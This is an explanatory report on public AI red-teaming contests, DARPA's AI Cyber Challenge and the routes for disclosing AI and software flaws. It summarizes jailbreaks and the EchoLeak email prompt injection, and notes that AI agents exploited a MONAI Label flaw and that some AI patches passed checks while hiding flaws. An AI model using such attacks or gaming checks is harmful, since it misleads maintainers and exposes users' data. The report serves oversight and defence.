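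This time participants tested one model, and they knew it was OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organizers wrote documentation that deliberately claimed too much for the model, then told a packed room that nobody would find a flaw in it. A flaw meant unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope set out in the documentation. Over two days, 495 people prepared 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation. The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not show the panel only the failures.

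Most participants began with what had worked the year before. One security engineer submitted jailbreaks, each a single prompt that produced something harmful, and the panel rejected them. The jailbreaks might have reflected a general weakness, or they might have been the few attempts out of many that happened to work. Jailbreaks were already well known, as the winner of the prize for best single submission noted in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, so OLMo's developers learned very little from one more example.

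The panel changed its rules during the first day. It began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then produced so many jailbreaks that by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. The engineer was annoyed, but he kept talking to the judges, learned to show that a whole type of request got through, and went home with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. In all, they put the bounties at $7,400 out of a possible $10,000. (DEF CON's own account says $7,850, shared by 48 people.)

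Two of the discoveries could not have come from the 2023 contest. A policy researcher noticed that the documentation could be read as endorsing OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it invented. The panel changed the documentation to rule out that use. While processing reports, the panel also discovered that OLMo's safety filter was set more loosely than intended. Instead of blocking the answer when it caught a harmful request, the filter prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. Many of the reported flaws therefore came from how the filter was connected to the model. A test result applies to a particular system with particular settings, so using it to judge the model alone can easily lead to mistakes.

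McGregor and colleagues write that the new wording on legal advice makes harm from responsible users much less likely. That seems optimistic, because many users will never read the changed document, and the model went on answering as before. They also say the reports would help improve the next versions of OLMo and its filter. The event was better evidence of the work involved in handling reports. Each of the 200 reports needed something like a small peer review, and some needed a lawyer or another specialist. Any agency or company that invites reports of AI flaws would face the same work. McGregor and colleagues credit Britain's AI Safety Institute with supplying code for the event, but they name no US agency among the contributors.

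### The NIST exercise

NIST's own experiment with public red teaming began a month later, in September 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it from the organizers' side. Humane Intelligence ran an online contest as part of a NIST pilot program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any adult living in the United States could enroll, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models in three roles, trying to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The spoilers were presumably a safe stand-in for information that must stay secret.

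The organizers then chose an in-person team from the 30 highest scorers. It met from October 24 to 26 at a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. Four companies or other owners had applied to have their systems tested. One system generated video from text, and another answered questions about documents. The testers, split into two teams, tried to cause failures in six categories from NIST's 2024 list of generative AI risks. They also assessed whether the list, which NIST recommends to others, was useful as a guide to red teaming.

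The roughly 40 researchers who took part found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST never published the study. The Decoder relayed claims that the reasons were political. It also noted that new federal guidelines were calling for the same kind of testing.

Kennedy and colleagues published their paper a year after the event. They thank colleagues at NIST and name its program as the host of the online round, but they attribute the in-person round to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner." They promise to discuss "scientifically significant results" but report no results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 139 methods were serious, how many were variations on one idea, or what the testers thought of NIST's list. The companies whose systems took part may have learned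 something, but everyone else who follows NIST's advice has had to do without the findings.

Singapore has been more open about a similar project. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) worked with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 on a contest to find cultural bias across nine countries and languages. IMDA held a second contest in 2026 and published a report on it.

### The Pentagon's crowdsourced tests

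The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had a more practical reason to recruit testers, since the military was deciding where to use these models. Its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming program held an exercise with cash bounties in the spring of 2024, then a second pilot on military medicine, again with Humane Intelligence. The office announced the second pilot's results in January 2025.

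For the medical pilot, unlike the DEF CON contests, the office recruited clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. It did so because most hackers can't tell whether a summary of a patient's notes leaves out something important. More than 200 people compared three popular language models in two uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. According to the announcement in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, they produced over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases."

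MeriTalk's headline, *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*, left out the word "potential" and so presented possible problems as confirmed ones. The total works out at about four findings per person, but without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether that is alarming or reassuring. The announcement also doesn't give the findings for each model, so it can't help a hospital choose among the three.

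The office itself was in a better position, because it could use the details when deciding what to buy. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the pilot was "complementary" to efforts to speed up the department's adoption of generative AI. The office in charge of testing the models was therefore also in charge of getting the military to use them. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a good reason to want the results made public.

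### Does red teaming miss the failures nobody expects?

In February 2025 DEF CON published its first *Hackers' Almanack*, a report on the previous summer's conference. It included a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit." Cattell, who had helped run both DEF CON contests and had called the first one "very successful," wrote in the chapter's main essay that public red teaming of an AI model "is not possible" under present conditions.

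Cattell argued that testers can only show that a model has failed if someone has stated what it is supposed to do, and that developers' descriptions of their models are too patchy for that. Developers also publish evaluations, but these check for problems that somebody has already thought of. A language model accepts so many different inputs that no team, at Microsoft or at NIST, can list all the ways it might go wrong, so there will always be "unknown unknowns." Software companies handle the same difficulty with disclosure programs and bug bounties. Cattell wanted the same for AI, with reports that include statistical evidence of a pattern. He aimed to make any break "expensive and short lived," and did not expect anyone to make a model unbreakable.

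Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) simplified this, reporting that red teaming doesn't account for unknown unknowns. In the essay, the descriptions and evaluations miss them, while traditional red teaming "looks for unknown problems." Cattell complained that for AI the term has come to mean running a set of prepared evaluations before release and reporting the scores. Axios was more accurate about the remedy. A one-off exercise can't keep up with failures that emerge unpredictably, however good the testers are.

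Cattell's former partners at Humane Intelligence had never claimed that contests were enough. When the 2023 results came out, its researchers said public red teaming was no substitute for other measures and noted that the contest had covered only text, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). Kennedy and colleagues, several of them from Humane Intelligence, published the fullest defense of the events in October 2025, though they don't mention the *Almanack*. They agree that red teaming is "not a silver bullet." In their view, companies' own teams miss failures because the testers are too alike, know too much about the system, and work from the developer's list of harms. They also say standard lists of risks are too general to fit a particular country or use. To address both problems, they propose bringing in a large and varied group of outsiders.

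That is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. People with different backgrounds will try different things, and Cattell's own trouble with grading at Howard University is evidence of this. But a bigger crowd doesn't help if nobody has written down what the model should do. A participant found the legal advice flaw in OLMo because they had a specific claim to test, which supports Cattell's view. His proposal also has a limit, since a reporting program can only collect failures that somebody has already run into and written up.

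### What replaced the contests

AI Village extended Cattell's argument in 2025. Its third event, which it planned to run online, invited people to attack the evaluations themselves and offered bounties for evidence that they were incomplete or contained errors, according to the group's *Generative Red Team 3*.

Larger contests now focus on AI agents. In the spring of 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran one with funding from Britain's AI institute and sponsorship from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The US institute at NIST co-judged the contest and later worked on another, with more than 400 participants and 250,000 attempts. In 2026 it published an analysis of that second competition, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale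 Red-Teaming Competition*.

Those numbers are far larger than DEF CON's, but the participants are fewer and more specialized. Community college students from 18 states took part in DEF CON's 2023 event, and some of the tasks needed no technical skill. People who write attacks on agents will find more serious security flaws, but they will probably miss the sort of mistake Chowdhury worried about, where a chatbot agrees with a misinformed user.

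Companies and nonprofits run many of the other public red-teaming events. OpenAI has held a red-teaming contest, and Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* asked the company to explain more fully how it acts on what participants find. Humane Intelligence sells red-teaming events as a service. It closed the last bounty contest on its own site in November 2025 and has been moving that program to Zindi, a platform for data science competitions. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 study by the research institute Data & Society, asked whose interests public red teaming serves. A client that pays for an event can usually decide whether anyone else sees the results.

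## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used AI for defense, unlike the red-teaming contests. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in ordinary software without human help. In the final, seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. This was strong evidence that AI could repair real code when a flaw was known to exist, but weaker evidence about flaws nobody had planted. It did not show whether the software's maintainers would accept the patches.

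The contest used open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which runs in hospitals, power plants and water systems. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), DARPA's counterpart for medicine, joined in March 2024 as cyberattacks on health care were increasing, according to DARPA (2024). ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the agency committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the technology into use. Prizes totaled $30.5 million. A semifinal at DEF CON in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security firm and one of the finalists.

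### One round, step by step

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), each system ran without help from its builders once a round began. It had almost no internet access, apart from approved language models and whatever it needed to build the code. In the final, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Competition organizers and members of three finalist teams, including the winning team, helped write that paper.

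One of the programs was libexif, a small library that reads the information cameras store in photo files. A system received libexif's source code, a proposed change to that code, a deadline, and tools for building and running the program. This challenge was a "delta scan," in which the system looked for flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. Of the 48 scored challenges, 32 were delta scans and 16 were full scans, where the flaws could be anywhere in the code.

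The organizers had planted the flaws but did not tell the systems how many there were. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on older real ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. One flaw in libexif was a dangling pointer, meaning the program kept using memory after releasing it.

Each system then had to find an input that made the program crash. All seven systems used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Most also had language models read the code and write inputs aimed at suspicious parts of it. This helped when an input had to follow strict rules that random changes rarely satisfy, such as the format of a PDF containing a form.

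The crashing input was the "proof of vulnerability." The organizers ran it themselves to confirm that the crash was repeatable. The fault also had to be in libexif rather than in the harness, the small test program that feeds data to libexif.

Next, the system submitted a patch as a set of changed lines. The organizers applied the patch, built the program and ran tests to check that its normal functions still worked. After the deadline, they tested the patch against every crashing input that any team or the organizers had found for the same flaw. A patch that stopped only its own team's example earned no points. Human reviewers could also reject patches that hid a flaw. The guide's example is a program that frees the same piece of memory twice, which a system could "fix" by making the program never free memory.

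Systems could earn extra points by judging whether bug reports were true (five of the 13 reports were false) and by bundling each proof with the matching patch and report. A maintainer who receives a bundle doesn't have to work out which items belong together.

### How speed and accuracy traded off

For each challenge, a team's score was

A × (proofs + patches + report judgments + bundles).

A proof was worth 2 points, a patch 6 and a correct judgment 1. Each value was multiplied by 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ twice the total time), so a submission made at the deadline was worth half as much. A correct bundle of a proof and a patch added half their combined value, plus 3 points if it also included the right bug report. Teams lost points for an incorrect bundle. The accuracy multiplier, A, was 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of the team's submissions that were accurate.

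Suppose a careful team and a fast team each have 10 hours to deal with one flaw, with no bug report. The careful team submits a correct proof, patch and bundle after five hours. The fast team does so after one hour, but also submits some patches that don't stop the crash.

| Team | Wrong patches | Proof + patch + bundle | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 1.5 + 4.5 + 3.0 = 9.0 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
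| Fast | 3 | 1.9 + 5.7 + 3.8 = 11.4 | 0.94 | 10.7 |
| Fast | 7 | 1.9 + 5.7 + 3.8 = 11.4 | 0.76 | 8.7 |

The fast team could submit six wrong patches and still win, but a seventh would put it behind. A real maintainer would probably be less forgiving after reading six bad patches.

The accuracy multiplier decided second place. Theori, a team of researchers from the United States and South Korea, earned 227 points before the multiplier, seven more than Trail of Bits. But only 44% of its submissions were accurate, so it lost about 16 points and finished third, winning $1.5 million less than it would have for second place.

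### The final

The scored round was due to open on June 26, 2025, and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on August 8. The scores below come from program manager Carney's slides for that announcement, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| Team | Score | Accurate submissions | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | $3 million |
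| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | |

Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won by a wide margin, largely because its system kept running. One challenge used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and needed about a terabyte of disk space. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped scoring around the time of that challenge, and Zhang and colleagues think lack of space was the likely cause. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. The ranking is therefore not a good measure of which team had the best methods for finding and fixing flaws.

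DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together the teams found 86% of the planted flaws (54 of 63) and patched 68% (43 of 63). It calls the second figure a share of the flaws "identified," but teams patched 80% of the flaws they found. In the semifinal, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The systems had clearly improved, but a rule change also helped, because in the semifinal a team got credit for a patch only if it had also proved the flaw itself.

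The average time to submit a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. It leaves out the 20 planted flaws that nobody patched, and it covers only the time until the organizers received a patch. In ordinary use, a maintainer would still have to review the patch and release a new version, and users would have to install it.

DARPA's cost figure is harder to interpret. It reported about $152 per "competition task" and compared this with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defines a task as one successful proof, patch, judgment or bundle, and puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000. That implies about 2,360 successes. But the seven teams would have had only about 1,400 successes if they had all proved, patched and bundled every planted flaw and judged every report correctly. The count probably includes repeated proofs of the same flaw,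 since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw.

Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. That figure is too high for a single system, because seven teams were working on the same flaws, but it leaves out the cost of the engineers' time and the $14 million the finalists received for development.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

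Because the organizers planted the flaws, they knew how many there were and could calculate a success rate. That rate covers only flaws that could crash a C or Java program through the harness. The bank app's missing permission check would not normally have qualified, because it would expose a customer's balance without crashing the app.

Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing. They then gave the crashing inputs to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, using a model from early 2025, and it patched 33 of the flaws correctly. Some flaws were backdoors marked with the word "flag," which a system could just delete. The organizers had deliberately made others easy to find to test patching. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied these basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top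 three.

The finalists found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Fifteen of these were in delta scans, where the proposed change was a strong clue about where to look.

They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Teams had patched 12 of those 25, and every team found at least one. Nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained, so a success rate can't be calculated.

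*Hack to the Future* describes what happened to them. Its author, Woeste, works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that helped coordinate the disclosures. The security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues before anything went to maintainers, to avoid adding to the low-quality reports they already receive. Some of the 27 turned out not to matter. For example, Apache POI, a library for reading Office files, warns its users to expect errors of any type when it processes a document, so an error there isn't a security flaw. Developers had already fixed some of the others. Woeste doesn't say how many reports or patches maintainers accepted, which would be the best single measure of the contest's practical value.

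The teams' later work provides better evidence. The Fuzzing Brain team reported 62 flaws in 26 projects. By Woeste's count, maintainers confirmed 43 of them and had already patched 36. Those maintainers had no stake in the contest, although the team chose which projects to examine.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Maintainers have good reason to read AI-written patches closely. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed Claude Code's patches by hand, 38% of those that passed every automatic check were wrong. For the dangling pointer in libexif, basic agents patched the place where the program crashed but left the faulty memory function unchanged. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The top two finalists did better, with error rates of 16% and 21%, but a maintainer would still have to check every patch to find the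 bad ones.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of newer agents and models. The best combinations patched about 45 correctly, up from 33 for the 2025 agent. About 20% of their passing patches were still wrong, and the weakest combination was wrong about 40% of the time. Having another AI choose among three agents' patches helped, because a clean repair tended to be easier to recognize next to a clumsy one.

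### Why DARPA used a hacker conference

The systems ran in the cloud weeks before DEF CON, so the final did not need to be in Las Vegas. DARPA said it was bringing an exhibit to the conference to speed up adoption of the technology. Visitors could meet the teams and see how the systems worked, and the speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the NIST center, among others (DARPA (2025)). DEF CON was also a good place to find entrants. Shellphish formed in 2005 to play in its hacking contest, and Theori had won that contest eight times.

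DARPA gained publicity and a technically skilled audience. Carney said members of the community had moved "from AI skeptics to advocates and adopters," but DARPA's announcement gives no figures to support this.

The prize format let DARPA compare seven approaches without having to choose one in advance. Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, finished fourth with a system whose code was more than 90% AI-written. The rules required every finalist to release its system as open-source software, so outsiders could inspect the winners' methods. DARPA planned to publish the full competition data in October 2025, but Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it had not yet been officially released.

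The teams built their systems for the contest rather than for later users. Four systems came out on the day of the announcement, and DARPA scheduled the other three for later that month. But *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that many were hard to reuse because they depended on the competition's infrastructure. To fix this, Team Atlanta's researchers at Georgia Tech built OSS-CRS, a common framework for running such systems. The framework moved to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed group, in April 2026. Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and nine of the flaws now have fixes.

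### Hospitals and newer models

There is less evidence of use in hospitals or other infrastructure. At the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that built their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure, including hospital systems. ARPA-H has also committed up to $43 million to its UPGRADE program, which Carney manages. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists Georgia Tech and Trail of Bits among the ten lead organizations, which will develop tools that find and fix flaws in medical devices. This is a harder problem than the contest's because hospitals usually can't edit a manufacturer's code. These plans and funding don't show that any hospital is safer yet.

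General-purpose AI now matches much of what the finalists built. The best agents in Team Atlanta's February 2026 test each patched slightly more of the planted flaws than all seven finalists had together. However, the agents were given the inputs that caused the crashes, while the finalists had to find them and handle dozens of challenges at once. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), from the university behind Fuzzing Brain, also found that general-purpose coding agents patched better overall than systems designed specifically for patching. Specialized systems have also improved. *Prism* (2026) describes one that coordinates several teams of AI agents and fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the challenge, at least 27 percentage points more than the systems its developers compared it with.

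The models have advanced a good deal since then. In November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and patch flaws (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). By early December, two other OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI institute had built to test hacking ability (Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). That test measures attack, not repair, so it can't be compared directly with DARPA's final. But the result strongly suggests that a 2025 system running on its original models would now be far behind at finding flaws.

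The contest's emphasis on patching looks sensible as AI speeds up bug discovery. By March 2026, security leaders were warning that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

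## Where does a report of an AI flaw go, and who acts on it?

Reports of ordinary software flaws follow an established process. The finder tells the vendor, the flaw gets a public number, and if attackers start using it, CISA can order civilian agencies to fix it. Reports of flaws in an AI model's behavior usually go to the company that built the model, which decides what to do. The clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June 2026 does little to change this, because its job is to use AI to find and fix software flaws.

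### From finder to patch

Suppose a student finds that a specially made PDF can take over the document reader in her bank's app. The bank bought the reader from another company, so she reports the flaw to that vendor. The vendor reproduces the problem, identifies which versions have it and starts writing a patch.

The flaw also needs a name, so that the bank, the vendor and the makers of scanning tools know they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each known flaw an identifier with a year and a number. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, runs the program, and CISA pays for it. More than 530 organizations can issue the numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and many of them are vendors that number flaws in their own products. If the vendor isn't one of them, the student or the vendor can ask MITRE for a number through a form on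 the CVE Program's contact page.

Usually the vendor then rates the flaw from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how hard the attack is and how badly it would affect the system's secrecy, accuracy and availability. When the vendor releases a fixed version and a public CVE record, the bank can check whether its own version is affected.

Most flaws get no further federal attention. But CISA can add a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy. Researchers can nominate a flaw by email or through an online form, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Debuts New Vulnerability Reporting Form*. Once a flaw is listed, civilian agencies get a deadline to deal with it. For example, the deadline was November 24, 2026 for flaws in Openwave software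 and Cisco's BroadWorks phone system, according to The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026). Patches were already out, but attackers were still using the flaws against systems that hadn't installed them.

AI software can follow the same route. In November 2026 CISA flagged a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for AI-assisted labeling of medical images. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents had used the flaw to gain full administrator access. A program like this has a name, maintainers and version numbers, so it fits the existing system whether or not it contains a model.

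### Where the route breaks

Jailbreaks fit much less well. In November 2024 a researcher, David Kuszmar, found that he could confuse ChatGPT about the year and then get it to help with things it would normally refuse, such as writing malware. The security news site BleepingComputer reported that he failed to reach the right people at OpenAI, and that CISA and the FBI didn't help. The site referred him to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers contact vendors. CERT/CC reached OpenAI and published a warning in January 2025. By then OpenAI had added some protection, but the trick still worked at least some of the time when BleepingComputer tried it.

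The vendor of the PDF reader can tell customers that version 4.2 is safe, but OpenAI had no patched version to announce because the same jailbreak could work again if reworded. Users of a hosted model may not know when it has changed.

There is also no agreed way to rate how severe an AI flaw is. A CVSS score doesn't account for how dangerous the model's answer is or how often an attack succeeds, which might be 5% of the time with one wording and 50% with another. Microsoft has published its own severity scale for AI flaws, but a "high" rating at one company may mean something different at another.

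The same flaw can affect many products at once. In April 2025 CERT/CC warned about two jailbreaks that worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other services. Companies build thousands of products on models like these, each with its own instructions and filters. A bank whose assistant runs on one of these models would have to try the attack itself to find out whether the assistant is exposed.

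Finally, it may be unclear who should fix the flaw. If the bank's assistant pays a fraudulent invoice because of hidden text, the model's developer could blame the firm that built the assistant. That firm could blame the bank for letting the assistant make payments without asking anyone. All three could reduce the risk, so each has an excuse to wait for the others.

Some attacks on AI get CVE numbers. In June 2025 Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a prompt injection in which a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft controlled the whole product and could close the path through which data could leak. It is much harder to assign a CVE number to a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions, because nobody can say when it has been fixed.

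A jailbreak without a CVE number or a clear remedy doesn't qualify for CISA's catalog, however many people use it. CISA acknowledged in a 2026 directive that a flaw can matter without a CVE number, but the directive doesn't apply to AI companies.

### CISA's part

CISA runs a disclosure service for flaws in other organizations' products. It works with CERT/CC through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform where the finder, the affected vendors and a coordinator can discuss a case privately. If a vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor. The threat of publication puts some pressure on software companies, but publishing a jailbreak is riskier because it could help attackers while giving users nothing to install.

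CISA also helps other organizations receive reports. Since 2021 it has offered federal agencies a shared platform where the public can report flaws in government websites. CISA (2021) estimated that the platform would save over $10 million. In July 2026, CISA, the NSA and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands issued guidance on setting up disclosure programs (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

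CISA's main work on AI incidents is a playbook it published in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the group Easterly had announced at Black Hat. CISA developed it from two exercises in 2024, in which about 150 people from government, AI companies and other businesses practiced responding to attacks on AI systems. The playbook contains checklists of what a company should tell CISA about an attack or flaw, and explains how CISA may analyze and share that information. For example, if the bank found that someone had tampered with its assistant's training data, it could describe the method to CISA, which could warn other banks without naming the bank that reported it.

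The playbook makes sharing voluntary and covers security more than the wider range of harmful model behavior. It came out six days before Trump took office and CISA began to lose staff. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) notes that the administration had frozen many of the agency's partnerships with infrastructure operators. The playbook is less useful when partners have fewer people to contact. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, wants the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships. Because the playbook was meant for sharing among partners, it would not by itself give outsiders a record of AI incidents.

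| What someone has found | Where the report goes | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a commercial or open-source program | The vendor or maintainer, then CERT/CC or CISA if nobody answers | The vendor or maintainer |
| A flaw in a federal agency's website | The agency, often through CISA's platform | The agency, which CISA can order to fix it |
| A software flaw that attackers are using | The vendor and CISA's catalog | The vendor; civilian agencies must meet CISA's deadline |
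| A jailbreak or other bad model behavior | The AI company; CERT/CC may help | The AI company, if it chooses |
| An attack on a company's own AI system | CISA, voluntarily, under the playbook | The company; CISA can advise it and warn others |

### The strain on the CVE program

The CVE program nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE warned that its contract was about to run out, and CISA extended it at the last moment. At the RSAC Conference in March 2026, a panel of security leaders from technology companies still called the system "weirdly fragile," according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026).

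Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led vulnerability response at CISA, said in August that the cyber vulnerability program was on a sound financial footing. She planned to start a new job in November, after nearly six years at the agency (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). A planned amendment to the annual defense bill would write CISA's role in the program into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials have warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

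By then the program had a second problem, the number of flaws AI was finding. GitHub, the code-hosting company, had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers by early August 2026, which one of its staff believed was an annual record for any issuer. CISA's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, up from a year earlier.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that software maintainers spent the first four months of 2026 dealing with a stream of inaccurate AI-written reports. The models then improved, and most of their reports became valid. But the false ones took more work to handle, because they could be so convincing that a maintainer might find it easier to change the code than to disprove the claim.

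More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for MITRE's July 30 forum on the subject. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), some participants described tenfold increases in reports, along with backlogs and burnout, while others had noticed no meaningful change. People with a backlog were probably more likely to attend, so these accounts aren't a reliable measure of the average workload. But AI is spreading one of the problems with jailbreaks to ordinary software. At the forum, Daniel Larson of CISA described tools that find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign a number or make a repair.

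More reports don't necessarily mean more danger. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help in the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%). CyberScoop reported that the rate was about the same for all flaws disclosed in that period. The count includes only flaws whose discovery someone credited to AI, and attackers may yet use more of them. For now, though, the main burden seems to be the time people spend sorting reports.

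AI can do some of that sorting and some of the fixing. Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes from a human reviewer. Reviewers can miss mistakes, so some of those fixes may still have been wrong, like the patches that passed Team Atlanta's tests.

The program's leaders disagree about whether it can keep up. Cerkovnik said it would "find a way to scale," but Katie Noble, a board member who leads product security response at Intel, was doubtful. In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were skeptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline figures for measuring progress.

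The program has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to number flaws that their models find in certain software. That authority does not cover jailbreaks of the models themselves.

### Gold Eagle

The administration's larger response to the flood of reports is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software flaws, find and confirm them, and help decide which to patch first. The White House (2026) announced the launch on July 14, twelve days after the deadline.

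Reports from AI tools arrive in large batches through VINCE. Software checks which flaws are real, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. CERT/CC can then contact the vendors. A senior official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would work on the fixes, and that Anthropic's Mythos would help look for flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle is also supposed to prevent wasted effort. For example, if a bank and a federal agency both planned to scan the same open-source program, one of them could scan something else.

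Gold Eagle sits in the Treasury Department, and the Pentagon and CISA help manage it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration did not specify at the launch which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. The clearinghouse coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make one.

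Under the order, the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure may take part voluntarily. The White House has added open-source partners without naming them. After the launch, the law firm McDonald Hopkins found that Gold Eagle was not open to the public and that it was unclear who else could use it (*Gold Eagle Initiative*).

Independent researchers can therefore expect little change. CISA tells them to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional vulnerability disclosure. They may benefit if Gold Eagle removes duplicates from the queue, but they may wait longer if it adds thousands of machine-written reports. Neither section 2(d) nor the launch announcement mentions credit, payment or a deadline for replying to researchers.

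Fear of lawsuits can make companies hesitate to share information about cyber threats. A 2015 law protects them from some of those suits, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The senior official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged." *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, suggested that contracts with participants might offer some protection if the law lapsed.

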